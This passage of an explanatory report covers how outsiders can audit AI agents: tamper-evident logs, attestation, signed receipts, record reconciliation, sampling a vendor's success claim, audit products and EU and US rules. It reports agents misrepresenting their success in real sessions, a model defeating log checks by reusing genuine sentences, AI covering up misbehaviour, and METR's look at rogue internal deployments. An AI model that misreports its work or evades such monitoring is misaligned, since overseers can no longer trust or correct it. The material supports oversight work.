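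A company can also change its judgement when it re-examines its own incidents. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that their targets were simulated. By September, after rerunning parts of the same transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

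METR's four-company report belongs to both groups, since it contains new test results from internal models and an overall judgement about risk.

| Case | Claim checked | Outsider's access | Method | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Whether the agent had become worse | Users' own sessions | Counts of the agent's actions over time | New facts: a measurable change in how the agent worked | Anthropic reversed three changes and widened its testing |
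| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | That the company had adequately assessed the risks of automated research | The company's written case | Review of the argument | Different judgement: inadequate support | Anthropic covered the subject again in August, and METR reviewed it again |
| Frontier Risk Report | Whether companies could keep control of their internal agents | Internal models, their raw reasoning and unpublished information | Tests and analysis of means, motive and opportunity | Both: small rogue deployments were plausible, highly robust ones were not | Companies approved what METR could disclose and commented on a draft |
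| AISI incident, July 2026 | Whether the model had good reason to treat its targets as simulated | Full transcripts and the models' written reasoning, but no training data | Reruns with edited evidence, and 100 simulated exercises | Both: new attack rates, and a dispute over why newer models did better | Anthropic published its own analysis and called the conduct severe |

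## How can an outsider know that the logs are complete and unaltered?

AISI could rerun the July attack because it held the full transcripts of its own test. An auditor of the refund agent would have to rely on logs that the shop or the vendor supplies. The auditor needs to know whether anybody changed those logs later, whether anything is missing, and whether each entry was true when the software wrote it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats these as separate questions because a log can pass a test for later changes and still be incomplete. Cryptography can work well for detecting later changes, but checking for missing or false entries usually requires a second record that somebody else wrote.

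### Detecting later changes

Suppose the shop keeps a refund log with one entry for each refund that the payment provider accepts. One day the log has three entries, and the first breaks the shop's rules because it records a refund above $100 that no employee approved.

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous entry's fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints. The table uses a toy rule that a reader can check by hand: multiply the previous fingerprint by 7 (starting from 0), add the refund in dollars and keep the last three digits.

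| Entry | Refund | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if the first refund were $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toaster, $140 | 140 | 090 |
| 2 | Lamp, $40 | 020 | 670 |
| 3 | Kettle, $60 | 200 | 750 |

If someone hides the breach by changing $140 to $90, an auditor who recalculates the chain will find that the first fingerprint and every later one are wrong. With the toy rule, a forger could easily find other refunds that end in 200. SHA-256 is designed to make finding such a match infeasible.

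However, anyone who controls the whole log can also recalculate the fingerprints, so that the forged log ends in 750 and passes the check. To guard against this, the shop must regularly give its latest fingerprint, here 200, to an outsider such as its auditor or a public timestamping service. The forged log won't match that fingerprint. Neither will a log with the kettle entry removed, even though the two remaining entries still form a valid chain.

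*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares a hash chain alone with a full system that also stores fingerprints of the log on a public blockchain. The test used a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions, tampered with at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing those at the final entry. It detected no forks, in which an operator keeps two consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. The full system detected all the tampering. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log.

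At the fees the study assumes, posting a fingerprint every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. If each of the refund shop's 1,000 daily runs produced eight events, the low-fee blockchain would cost about $67 a year, with a new fingerprint roughly every 18 minutes. An intruder could still rewrite anything logged since the last fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper if both sides have agreed on one in advance.

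### Finding one entry among a million

Checking an old entry in a hash chain requires recalculating every link after it. A Merkle tree makes the check much faster. The software fingerprints every entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing with the results until one fingerprint, the root, remains. Each round halves the number of fingerprints, so a million entries take about 20 rounds.

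To prove that the kettle refund is among a million entries, the shop gives the auditor that entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each round. The auditor combines them in order and compares the result with the root the shop lodged earlier. The 20 fingerprints take up 640 bytes, and the auditor doesn't see any other customer's refund. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof. Building the tree also takes little computation. A system for small devices in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) processed more than 130,000 log entries a second.

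The proof establishes that the kettle refund is in the log, but can't show that every other refund is there too.

### Hardware attestation

Unlike a lodged fingerprint, hardware attestation can provide evidence of which program wrote the log. The processor loads a program into an isolated area and takes a fingerprint of its code. On request, the hardware platform signs a statement containing this fingerprint and another of the program's input and output. An outsider checks the signature, then compares the code's fingerprint with that of the published program.

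In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a particular safety filter. The check caught all 210 simulated forgeries. The agent and its filters took 25% to 38% longer to run, and each signed statement added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as one that could run the agent without attestation, but still only 19 cents an hour.

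*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) uses similar hardware to build the log itself in protected memory. Each step took 7% longer on average than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. The prototype lacked one planned protection between agents, which the researchers estimated would add very little delay.

Attestation depends on the hardware maker or cloud provider protecting its signing keys and measuring the code correctly. The outsider also needs an up-to-date list of approved program fingerprints, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out, and the program must have no weakness that lets the agent bypass it. Even then, attestation proves only which code ran, not that the code works correctly. One of the filters Jin and colleagues used, for example, recognised just 54% of unsafe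 content. Similarly, if the refund agent's program calculated the 30-day limit wrongly, the shop could still get a valid attestation for the faulty calculation.

### Signed receipts

A receipt is a signed record of a single tool call, and its value depends on who holds the signing key. In Basu (2026), *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the software that runs the agent signs each receipt with a key that the language model can't access. The software then compares the model's claims with the receipts. In constructed test cases, this check caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. The method would help the shop catch an agent that claims a refund it never issued. It gives an outside auditor little protection against the shop or vendor, because whoever holds the key can sign a false receipt.

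*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the call hold the signing key. The payment provider would sign a receipt for each refund request, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. A receipt occupies 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to verify, excluding the network delay of sending it to the log. In the kettle run, the provider would have issued two receipts, even though its reply to the original request came too late.

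This design depends on the provider being honest and keeping its key safe. It produces no evidence of actions that don't involve a participating service. The operator of the public log could also return ten valid receipts and withhold ten others, and the owner couldn't tell from the ten returned that any were missing. The biggest practical obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

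### Missing and false entries

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Hearsay* that records can pass a hash-chain check even if they were false when the software wrote them. They made a programming agent's software omit the model's reply from the record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the software's own hash-chain check. Among 16 agent frameworks, they found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

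Omissions also occur without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, the software rejects them and records neither the model's message nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 unaltered runs with one model. Careful reading can miss many alterations. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, their best-performing LLM reader detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals.

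An agent can also put a false statement into an otherwise accurate log. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. A hash chain would preserve those statements exactly as the agents wrote them.

Logs should therefore be stored outside the agent's reach, under an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. Otherwise an agent that makes a mistake, or an intruder who takes control of it, could erase the evidence. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, keeps its log on a different machine from the agent. Dai and colleagues made their recorder the agent's only route to the network, and no connection bypassed it in 84 runs. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein,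 2026) sets out METR's general case for treating such systems as security-critical.

### Reconciling the refund log with the payment records

Reconciliation compares two records of the same events, ideally kept by parties that don't control each other. Zhao recommends deciding on the claim, the period, the required records, who writes them and the decision rule before anyone looks at the evidence. Here the claim is that the log contains every refund the agent issued that day and that the payment provider paid each one. The auditor should get the payment records directly from the provider so that the shop can't edit them first.

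| Order | Refund log | Payment provider | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | $140 | $140 paid | Match |
| Lamp | $40 | $40 rejected | Logged but never paid |
| Kettle | $60 | $60 paid | Match |
| Kettle | No entry | $60 paid | Paid but not logged |
| Total | $240 | $260 paid | $20 difference |

The refund log's hash chain is intact because nobody altered it. The second kettle refund is missing because the original request timed out and the software logs a refund only when it receives an acceptance. The lamp entry is wrong because the software treated an accepted request as a completed payment. Comparing totals would have understated the problem, since the unpaid $40 offsets most of the extra $60.

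The auditor can count each log entry as a match for only one payment. If the auditor checked only that every payment had an entry with the same order and amount, both kettle payments would match the single $60 entry. Dai and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked a model to evade their checks. The model succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record. After they allowed each sentence to count only once, it failed in all 50 further attempts.

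The auditor still has to establish who issued the second refund for the kettle. In Zhao's invented example, a signed log contains three emails but the mail server recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account, so Zhao classes that email as undecidable. In the kettle case, the auditor can tell that the agent issued both refunds because the trace of the run contains both calls to the refund tool.

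One confirmed error disproves the claim, but confirming the claim takes much more evidence. The payment provider's records must cover every way the agent can return money. If the agent can also issue store credit, the provider will have no record of those refunds, and the auditor will need another source for them.

Zhao did not test the method, but Dai and colleagues tested a similar two-way comparison on programming agents. An independent recorder logged the traffic between the agent's software and the model, the programs the agent started, and the files it changed. With all the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The second record took up 2.78 times as much space as the first, but would have needed only 1.08 times as much without duplicate copies. The tasks lasted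 at most seven minutes, so the tests don't show how well the method works on an agent that runs for days.

The second record must also come from a system that recorded the event directly. In another test, the software changed a failed result to a pass before sending it to the model, so the log of model traffic also showed a pass. The record of which programs had run revealed the change in all 11 cases. For refunds, the model developer's log can confirm what the agent's software sent to the model, but only the payment provider can confirm what happened to the money.

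An operator who controls both records could falsify both. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched their recorder's version exactly.

### Inspecting private conversations

Refund records contain little personal detail, but the conversations behind them may include addresses, health problems or family disputes. An outsider can examine these conversations in redacted form, on the company's premises or through aggregated results.

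**Redaction** removes names and other identifying details before the auditor sees a conversation. The auditor may then miss that two refunds went to the same person, unless the shop replaces each name with a consistent code. Redaction can also remove the evidence itself, such as a complaint's hidden instruction that led the agent to pay.

Encryption can limit how many conversations the shop has to reveal. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system can encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand needs only three keys, and can then check the decrypted text against the lodged fingerprint. The auditor should choose the sample, because the shop could leave out the worst cases, and should choose it after the shop has lodged the fingerprint. If 5% of conversations contain a serious fault, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one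 faulty conversation.

Privacy rules may also require the shop to delete old conversations. *aiAuthZ* erases the text but keeps its fingerprint, so the chain still passes its check. An auditor can then confirm what the agent decided, but can't read the conversation to judge whether the decision was right.

**On-site review** lets an outsider read full conversations on the company's own systems without taking copies away. The reviewer sees details that redaction would remove, but other experts can't check the reviewer's interpretation, and the work is slow. METR spent three weeks on each of its stress tests of monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. At 12 minutes per run, one person could read about 600 runs in that time.

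The company may also control what a reviewer can publish, whatever kind of access it gives. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact their work, although it made no redactions. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal report and expect different terms for future reviews.

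**Aggregated analysis** runs a program or an LLM judge over all the conversations and releases only totals. It can cover far more conversations than a person could read, but an outsider who sees only the totals can't tell real failures from the judge's false alarms. Zhang published example transcripts with the rates, so readers can check some of the grading. Companies may also withhold very small counts to avoid identifying a customer, which can hide the rare, serious failures that an auditor most needs to see.

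## What does a formal audit examine, and when is one required?

A formal audit examines what its criteria specify, which may be the company's procedures, its security or a particular claim about results. Many audits of AI companies never look at how well an agent does its job. As of December 2026, the law rarely requires anyone to commission an audit of an AI agent. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and most vendors will assess themselves even after those rules take effect.

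### Four products sold as assurance

Suppose the shop asks the refund agent's vendor about quality, and the vendor sends a folder of certificates and reports. The folder could contain any of these:

| Product | What the conclusion covers | Does the assessor test the agent's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's system for managing AI meets the standard | No |
| SOC 2 report, or a similar accountant's report on AI | The company's controls are well designed and, in some reports, worked over a stated period | Usually not, though the assessor may inspect records of the company's own tests |
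| AIUC-1 certificate | The agent and its safeguards meet a standard written for AI agents | Yes, in test scenarios |
| Audit of a specific claim | Whether the evidence supports one statement, such as a success rate | Yes, if the claim is about behaviour |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for how an organisation manages its AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, review its own performance and correct problems. A vendor could meet these requirements while its agent gets one refund in eight wrong, as long as it measures the errors and has a process for handling them. The certificate is still some evidence that a named person at the vendor will respond when the shop reports a fault. It may cover only some of the vendor's products, so the shop should read its scope.

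An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The report covers a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches a particular problem. For a Type 1 report, the accountants assess how the controls are designed as of a given date. For a Type 2 report, they also assess whether the controls worked over a period of months.

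Accounting firms now sell similar reports on AI. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* describes an "AI Risk Report" under AICPA standards that can cover governance, risk management, security, privacy and how a company develops and deploys models. PwC advertises the report as clear evidence that a client manages its AI systems to "produce consistent, reliable outcomes". Evidence about controls supports that claim only indirectly. Suppose the vendor's control is to test every new prompt on 200 scripted refunds and have a manager approve the results. The auditor picks 25 prompt changes and finds a test record and an approval for each, so the vendor followed the control every time. If the manager approves any score above 80%, the agent can still fail often.

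The AI Underwriting Company developed AIUC-1 specifically for agents. Certification combines a review of safeguards with technical tests, such as attempts to make the agent leak data or break its rules. These tests are closer to what the shop wants to know, but the testers choose the scenarios, so an agent that resists a hundred attacks may still misread the 30-day limit in ordinary requests.

Only an audit of the specific claim can confirm or refute an advertised success rate, but it is the narrowest of these products. A shop that worries mainly about theft of customer data would learn more from the SOC 2 report.

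### An audit of the claim that the agent succeeds in 92% of cases

Suppose the vendor claims the refund agent succeeds in 92% of cases (an illustrative figure), and the shop hires an auditor to check this claim for November.

The auditor has to define the claim before seeing any results. Here a run succeeds if the decision follows the shop's policy, the customer receives the right amount exactly once, and the agent's final message is true. The cases are all requests that reached the agent, including those the customer abandoned. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors be free to set their own metrics, because validating only a company's preferred ones leaves the company in control of the result. But if the vendor's brochure defined success as a conversation that wasn't handed over to staff, the auditor should report that figure too. Otherwise the vendor can fairly object that it never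 made the claim the audit refuted.

The auditor then needs the full list of runs. The shop's message system received 30,000 requests in November, but the vendor's log contains only 29,400 runs. The auditor adds the missing 600 to the list and uses the shop's messages and payment ledger to grade any that are sampled. Leaving them out could overstate the agent's success rate. If the agent succeeded in 92% of the logged runs and failed in all the missing ones, the true rate would be 90.2%. If the vendor refuses access to records without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* advises the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

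The auditor draws 400 runs at random from the complete list, and neither company knows in advance which ones. If the agent's true success rate is 92%, a sample of this size has a margin of error of about ±2.7 points, so small exaggerations are hard to detect. The result would exclude a claimed rate of 92% nearly nine times in ten if the true rate were 87%, but less than a quarter of the time if it were 90%.

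Two reviewers grade each run without seeing the vendor's grade or each other's, and a third settles their disagreements. At 12 minutes per run, the two reviewers need 160 hours between them. They find that 348 of the 400 runs succeeded, which gives:

87.0% ± 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 400) = 87.0% ± 3.3 points

The 95% interval runs from about 83.7% to 90.3%, so it excludes the vendor's 92%. If the vendor's figure were right, the reviewers would have found about 32 failures, but they found 52.

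Before publishing, the auditor should give the vendor a chance to correct factual errors, which *Frontier AI Auditing* describes as part of a fair process. If the vendor shows that eight of the 52 failures were successes, the success count rises to 356 and the interval just reaches 92%, which could change the verdict. The vendor has no reason to point out runs that the reviewers passed by mistake, so the auditor should also recheck some of the successes to avoid making only corrections that favour the vendor.

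The auditor also tests the controls that the evidence depends on, such as who can delete a run from the log and whether the vendor records every change to the prompt. For a strict rule like the $100 limit, the auditor can check every large refund in the payment ledger instead of a sample.

The audit report should state the claim being tested, the definition of success, the period and agent versions covered, the sampling method, and anything the auditor could not check. Its conclusion might read: "We estimate that the agent succeeded in 87.0% of 30,000 requests in November (95% interval 83.7% to 90.3%). The evidence does not support the claim of 92%."

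A good result would need equally careful wording. If 372 of the 400 runs had succeeded, the interval would run from 90.5% to 95.5%. That is consistent with a 92% success rate, but it does not establish that the agent succeeds in *at least* 92% of cases. Establishing that would take at least 378 successes, so that the whole interval lies above 92%.

### How a new model or prompt makes an audit stale

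Suppose the vendor changed the agent's prompt on the night of 15 November, and the sample contains 200 runs from each half of the month. In the first half, 182 runs succeeded (91%), compared with 166 (83%) in the second. The audit's 87% is a correct average for November, but it describes neither version of the agent. The old version may well have met the vendor's claim. The version that customers now use has a success rate between 78% and 88%.

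A new model can also make an audit's conclusions unreliable the day after the audit ends. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system. When a condition no longer holds, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone has reviewed the change. For the refund agent, the list should also include the prompt, the tools and the refund policy.

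This works only if somebody notices the change. Chauvin and colleagues detected 37 suspected changes in model services, which suggests that a vendor renting its model from another company may not know about every adjustment. Customers' behavior can change too, so an audit from November may not apply in January, when people return Christmas presents, even if the agent is the same.

But a new audit after every corrected spelling mistake would be wasteful. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that the field has no agreed threshold for when a change requires recertification. The shop and the auditor could set their own rule in advance. After each change to the model or prompt, the vendor would rerun the fixed test tasks and the shop would grade 200 new runs. They would commission a new audit if either result fell below an agreed level. A good result from this smaller check would be a reason to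 keep using the agent, but the vendor should not advertise it as an audit of the new version.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that would verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices, and a scale for how thoroughly the auditor has examined the company. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. The paper concerns developers of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available, and focuses on those that keep their model weights private.

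The refund agent's vendor is outside this scope because it builds on someone else's model without significantly extending what the model can do. Under the proposal, however, an audit of a downstream company such as this vendor is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Added access | What auditors do | What can still escape them | Duration and rough cost |
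|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of the system, the model's written reasoning, the option to switch filters off, and some internal documents | Test for dangerous capabilities and interview key staff | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, incident records, and staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's evaluations and confirm that the audited model is the deployed one | Hidden systems, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | Months; $1 million or more |
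| AAL-3, high | All models and training data, and any process or decision | Monitor continuously and review major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, and physical sites at short notice | Inspect hardware, arrive unannounced and use several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

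The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without checking. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements, and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that some other industries would not call such a review an audit. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, but assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume a well-funded attempt to cheat, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

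A high level means that the auditor's conclusion, good or bad, is more likely to be right, not that the company is safe. A developer could pass at AAL-1 and fail at AAL-3 because the deeper review found a problem that the shallower one missed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 if large investments began soon. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

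Auditors get broader access at higher levels partly to avoid what the proposal calls abstraction error, which means judging a whole system or company from one part of it. For example, an auditor who tested only the model underlying Claude Code in March 2026 would have found nothing wrong, because the faults behind users' complaints were in the software and settings around the model.

The other reason is that a one-time review goes out of date. Under the proposal, how often something is checked depends on how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would continuously check settings and the model's behaviour, which can change at any time.

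Continuous monitoring would have caught the prompt change of 15 November if the vendor's settings had been in its scope. Detecting a fall in the success rate is harder because faster detection brings more false alarms. The stricter CUSUM alarm described earlier gave a false alarm about every 75 days. If each alarm suspended the refund agent's certificate, the vendor would lose it about five times a year because of false alarms. An alarm should therefore start a review, and only a confirmed problem should affect the certificate.

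### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act is the most detailed law on monitoring and assessing AI systems. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Most of its duties to log, monitor and report apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can be classified as high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, law enforcement, migration and justice, or under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

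These duties do not yet apply. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which the EUR-Lex record of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shows as signed on 8 July 2026 and in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

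Handling refunds is not on the Annex III list. The main new obligation is transparency. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required providers, in this case the vendor, to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot.

That could change if the shop also let the agent assess customers' creditworthiness and decide who may pay in instalments. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A shop could therefore take on most of the obligations in the next table by rewriting a prompt, and it would have no right to the vendor's help if the vendor had ruled out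 such use.

| Duty for high-risk systems | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan | Monitor the system according to the instructions, and give trained staff the authority to oversee it |
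| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days | Tell the provider immediately, then the seller and the authorities |
| Assessment | Assess compliance before sale and after a substantial modification | For credit, some insurance and public services, assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events over its whole lifetime. Companies must keep those logs for at least six months, though other laws, especially on personal data, can change that minimum. Six months may be too short for an audit. If the vendor claims a success rate for the whole of 2028 and an auditor arrives in January 2029, the logs from the first half of the year may be gone. The duty to keep logs also covers only those under each company's control, so it does not fill the gaps between the records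 of the model developer, the vendor and the shop.

After a system is sold, the provider must monitor it well enough to judge whether it still complies and, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The Commission originally had to adopt a template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, instead requires it to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers three months before the Annex III rules apply. A deployer that has reason to believe the system presents a risk even when used as instructed must stop using it and notify the authorities and the provider or seller.

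A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the normal reporting deadline at 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or an infrastructure disruption. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the cause, so it should save the model version, prompt and logs before it tries a fix.

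These deadlines depend on when the company becomes aware of the incident. A company with poor monitoring could discover a discriminatory pattern in credit decisions after a year, report it 15 days later and still meet the deadline. A gradual fall in accuracy may never count as a serious incident.

Providers assess their own systems for most uses on the Annex III list. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns points 2 to 8 of the list to internal control, a procedure with no outside assessor. *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment*, a guide to these procedures, lists these uses as employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and critical infrastructure. For biometric systems, a provider may choose internal control only if it fully applies the EU's harmonised standards. Otherwise, it needs a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority.

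Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the checks that a provider carries out itself under internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, and checks the system's design and development process. The Act also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A vendor of a credit agent could therefore declare 92% accuracy without an outsider regrading any of the agent's decisions.

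The European Commission's *Annex VII* has a notified body examine the quality management system and the technical documentation, and then keep the quality system under surveillance. The body does not necessarily recheck the system's decisions, but this is still a stronger check than self-assessment because an outsider reads the evidence. The certificate for an Annex III system can last up to four years, although the notified body must act if it finds that the system no longer complies.

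Providers that assess themselves still face some outside scrutiny. National authorities can demand a provider's logs, documentation, and training and test data, and can see the source code if other checks prove insufficient. They would normally use these powers after a system is on the market. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses if self-assessment proves ineffective, but it must consider whether enough qualified assessors exist.

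A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The prompt change that lowered the refund agent's success rate from 91% to 83% would make the audit of that rate out of date, but a provider of a high-risk agent might argue that a similar change left its system compliant and so did not require a new assessment.

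Whether a system needs assessment also depends on when it was released. According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant deadline can keep selling that model without the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A vendor could release a hiring agent in November 2027 and avoid assessment for some time. Frequent updates would make that exemption harder to keep, although there will probably be disputes over which updates count as significant design changes.

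The Omnibus also changed who supervises some agents. If the same company develops both the general-purpose model and the agent built on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the agent, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and financial institutions. National authorities supervise a vendor that builds on another company's model.

### Rules for model developers

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the refund agent, have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. *AI Audits*, a policy memo from about September 2025, finds no general audit requirement in these rules. It points to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Under the Code, a developer's report on each model should include any results from independent model evaluators and security reviewers, or explain why there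 are none. By September 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A developer can therefore follow this part of the Code without an outside evaluation if it gives a reason. This is weaker than an audit mandate, but it lets the regulator see when a developer has had no outside check.

California and New York both considered mandatory audits and then dropped them. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill later that month, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and disclose how far they used outside evaluators.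 New York's RAISE Act also originally included an annual audit requirement, which was removed during drafting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

*AI Audits* acknowledges that these changes make the laws easier to implement and reduce the risk to trade secrets. It objects that nobody outside a company checks whether the company follows its own safety plan until something has gone wrong. It admits that the benefit of mandatory AI audits is uncertain, but supports them by pointing to other industries, such as carmaking, where regulators moved to independent emissions checks after a scandal.

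Two other state bills, Illinois's HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668, kept the audit and would require large developers to hire an outside auditor at least once a year. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol and would have access to all materials reasonably necessary to do so. The developer would have to publish the report within 90 days and give the state's attorney general an unredacted copy on request. Fines could reach $1 million. Both were still bills when the memo described them, so a developer should check whether these or other states have since passed an audit requirement.

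Even these audits would test compliance with a safety protocol, not how often an agent makes mistakes. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires something closer to an audit of results. An employer there may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, by comparing how often people of different sexes and ethnic groups are selected or given high scores. An agent that ranks job applicants could fall under this law. The refund agent will probably be audited only if the shop insists on it in its contract with the vendor.

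## What makes an auditor's report truthful?

An auditor is more likely to report truthfully if it can't lose future work by reporting bad news and if someone else may check its findings. Audits rarely meet these conditions, because the audited company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire it. If the vendor commissioned the audit of the refund agent's 92% success rate, an auditor who reported 87% could lose next year's contract to a more lenient firm. In the earlier example, the shop hired the auditor and wanted to know the true rate, which removed part of the problem. The vendor would normally have paid for the certificates in its own folder.

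### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict of interest comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a reformed audit system in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution on three visits and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

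The old system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

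The experiment covered 473 plants and ran for two years. About half the plants stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund in the first year. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest received 40,000 or 35,000.

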